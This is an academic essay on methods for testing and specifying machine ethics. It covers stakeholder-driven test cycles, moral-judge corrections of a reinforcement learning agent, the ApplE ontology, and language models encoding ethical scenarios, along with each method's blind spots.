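People may find it easier to object to a verdict than to examine a model. In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues propose a testing cycle based on this idea. A program generates scenarios in which ethical principles conflict, runs the system on them and uses an ethical model to decide whether the system passed. People with a stake in the system see a selection of results and point out the ones they disagree with. A learning program then adjusts the ethical model, and the cycle repeats until nobody finds another wrong result.

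In their example, a self-driving car has to make way for an ambulance. Blocking the ambulance is worth −1, damaging another car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. The car fails the test if it blocks the ambulance to avoid damaging another car, but passes if it does so to avoid killing a pedestrian.

Suppose people object to the first result only when the ambulance could easily have taken another route. The model has no variable for this, so people now give different verdicts on two scenarios with the same encoding, and no choice of the three numbers can match both. By the supervenience test, this is a sign of a missing fact, but a learning program that only adjusts the numbers would produce a compromise that hides the omission. Whoever runs the cycle should look for a new variable when no numbers can fit the objections. People also need to be told about the other route before they can object,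 and a generator limited to the model's own variables would never include it in a scenario.

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), people correct an agent while it works. The agent learns by trial and error to deliver packages across a narrow bridge, and a separate ethics module holds rules that link facts to obligations. At first, the agent may ignore a person who has fallen into the water. A *moral judge*, such as a group of stakeholders, then tells the agent that it had a reason to rescue the person, and the agent adds the rule "if someone is in the water, rescue them". Further corrections teach the agent which obligation takes priority when two conflict.

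A correction based on something that actually happened can add a factor that nobody had included in the agent's rules. The disadvantage is that someone may drown before the agent learns the rule. The agent also needs to be able to detect and represent that a person is in the water, or it cannot use the correction.

The agent also inherits the judge's values. Dargasz suggests that an agent that has learned to put rescue first, and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning, is arguably reasoning soundly. Many people who reject the push in the trolley case would disagree. In the prototype, the judge is a program with fixed rules. This is a reasonable way to test whether the agent learns what it is taught, but it doesn't test whether human judges would notice what the designer forgot.

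### Ready-made vocabularies and machine-written encodings

Designers can also start from an existing *ontology*, which in computer science means a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2025) worked with an applied ethicist to develop *ApplE*, an ontology for applied ethics. It has categories for agents and their roles, the people affected, intentions, the principles an action upholds or violates, and the severity, usefulness and duration of its consequences. HERA's models have no place for roles or duration, so ApplE's categories might remind a designer of something that HERA's would not.

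Aijaz and colleagues test ApplE on the case of a doctor who prescribes a teenager thirty tablets of a powerful opioid after dental surgery. The doctor means well but does not fully understand the risk of addiction and breaks a policy on doses. The patient gets some pain relief but becomes addicted. A rule multiplies the scores for a consequence's severity, usefulness and duration, then adds scores for the doctor's intention, a violated principle and an upheld principle. An action counts as morally wrong if the total is negative, as it is for this prescription.

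As printed, the rule considers one consequence at a time, so the addiction alone can make the prescription wrong, and the pain relief never offsets it. A designer who adopted the vocabulary for its useful categories would also take on this way of weighing good against bad, perhaps without noticing.

Aijaz and colleagues checked the ontology with *competency questions*, which are queries with known answers. When they asked who took part in the prescription, it returned the doctor and the patient. All the queries in this set gave the expected results, but this shows only that the ontology can retrieve what people have entered. A manufacturer that had played down the risk of addiction would be missing from the answer unless someone had added it. Aijaz and colleagues concede that the representation could omit something that would change the decision, though they do not readily expect this.

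A language model could write the whole encoding from a story by naming the variables, proposing an equation for each consequence and suggesting utilities. A reasoner such as HERA would then apply a moral principle. The formal rules would catch some mistakes, such as a variable that depends on itself, but not a well-formed equation that the story does not support. For example, a language model encoding the story of Mr Smith might assume that exercise is safe for him, as HERA's designers did.

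Language models can also miss relevant factors, as the MOREBENCH tests showed. Later models may do better, but a designer would still have to check what they left out and what they added.

Additions are easier to check than omissions, because each one appears as a line in the encoding. A reviewer can look for the sentence in the story that supports each line and mark any unsupported line as an assumption. To look for omissions, a designer could have several language models encode the same story independently and compare their variables. If only one model includes the state of Mr Smith's knee, the designer can ask him about it. The comparison can't reveal a variable that every model omits.
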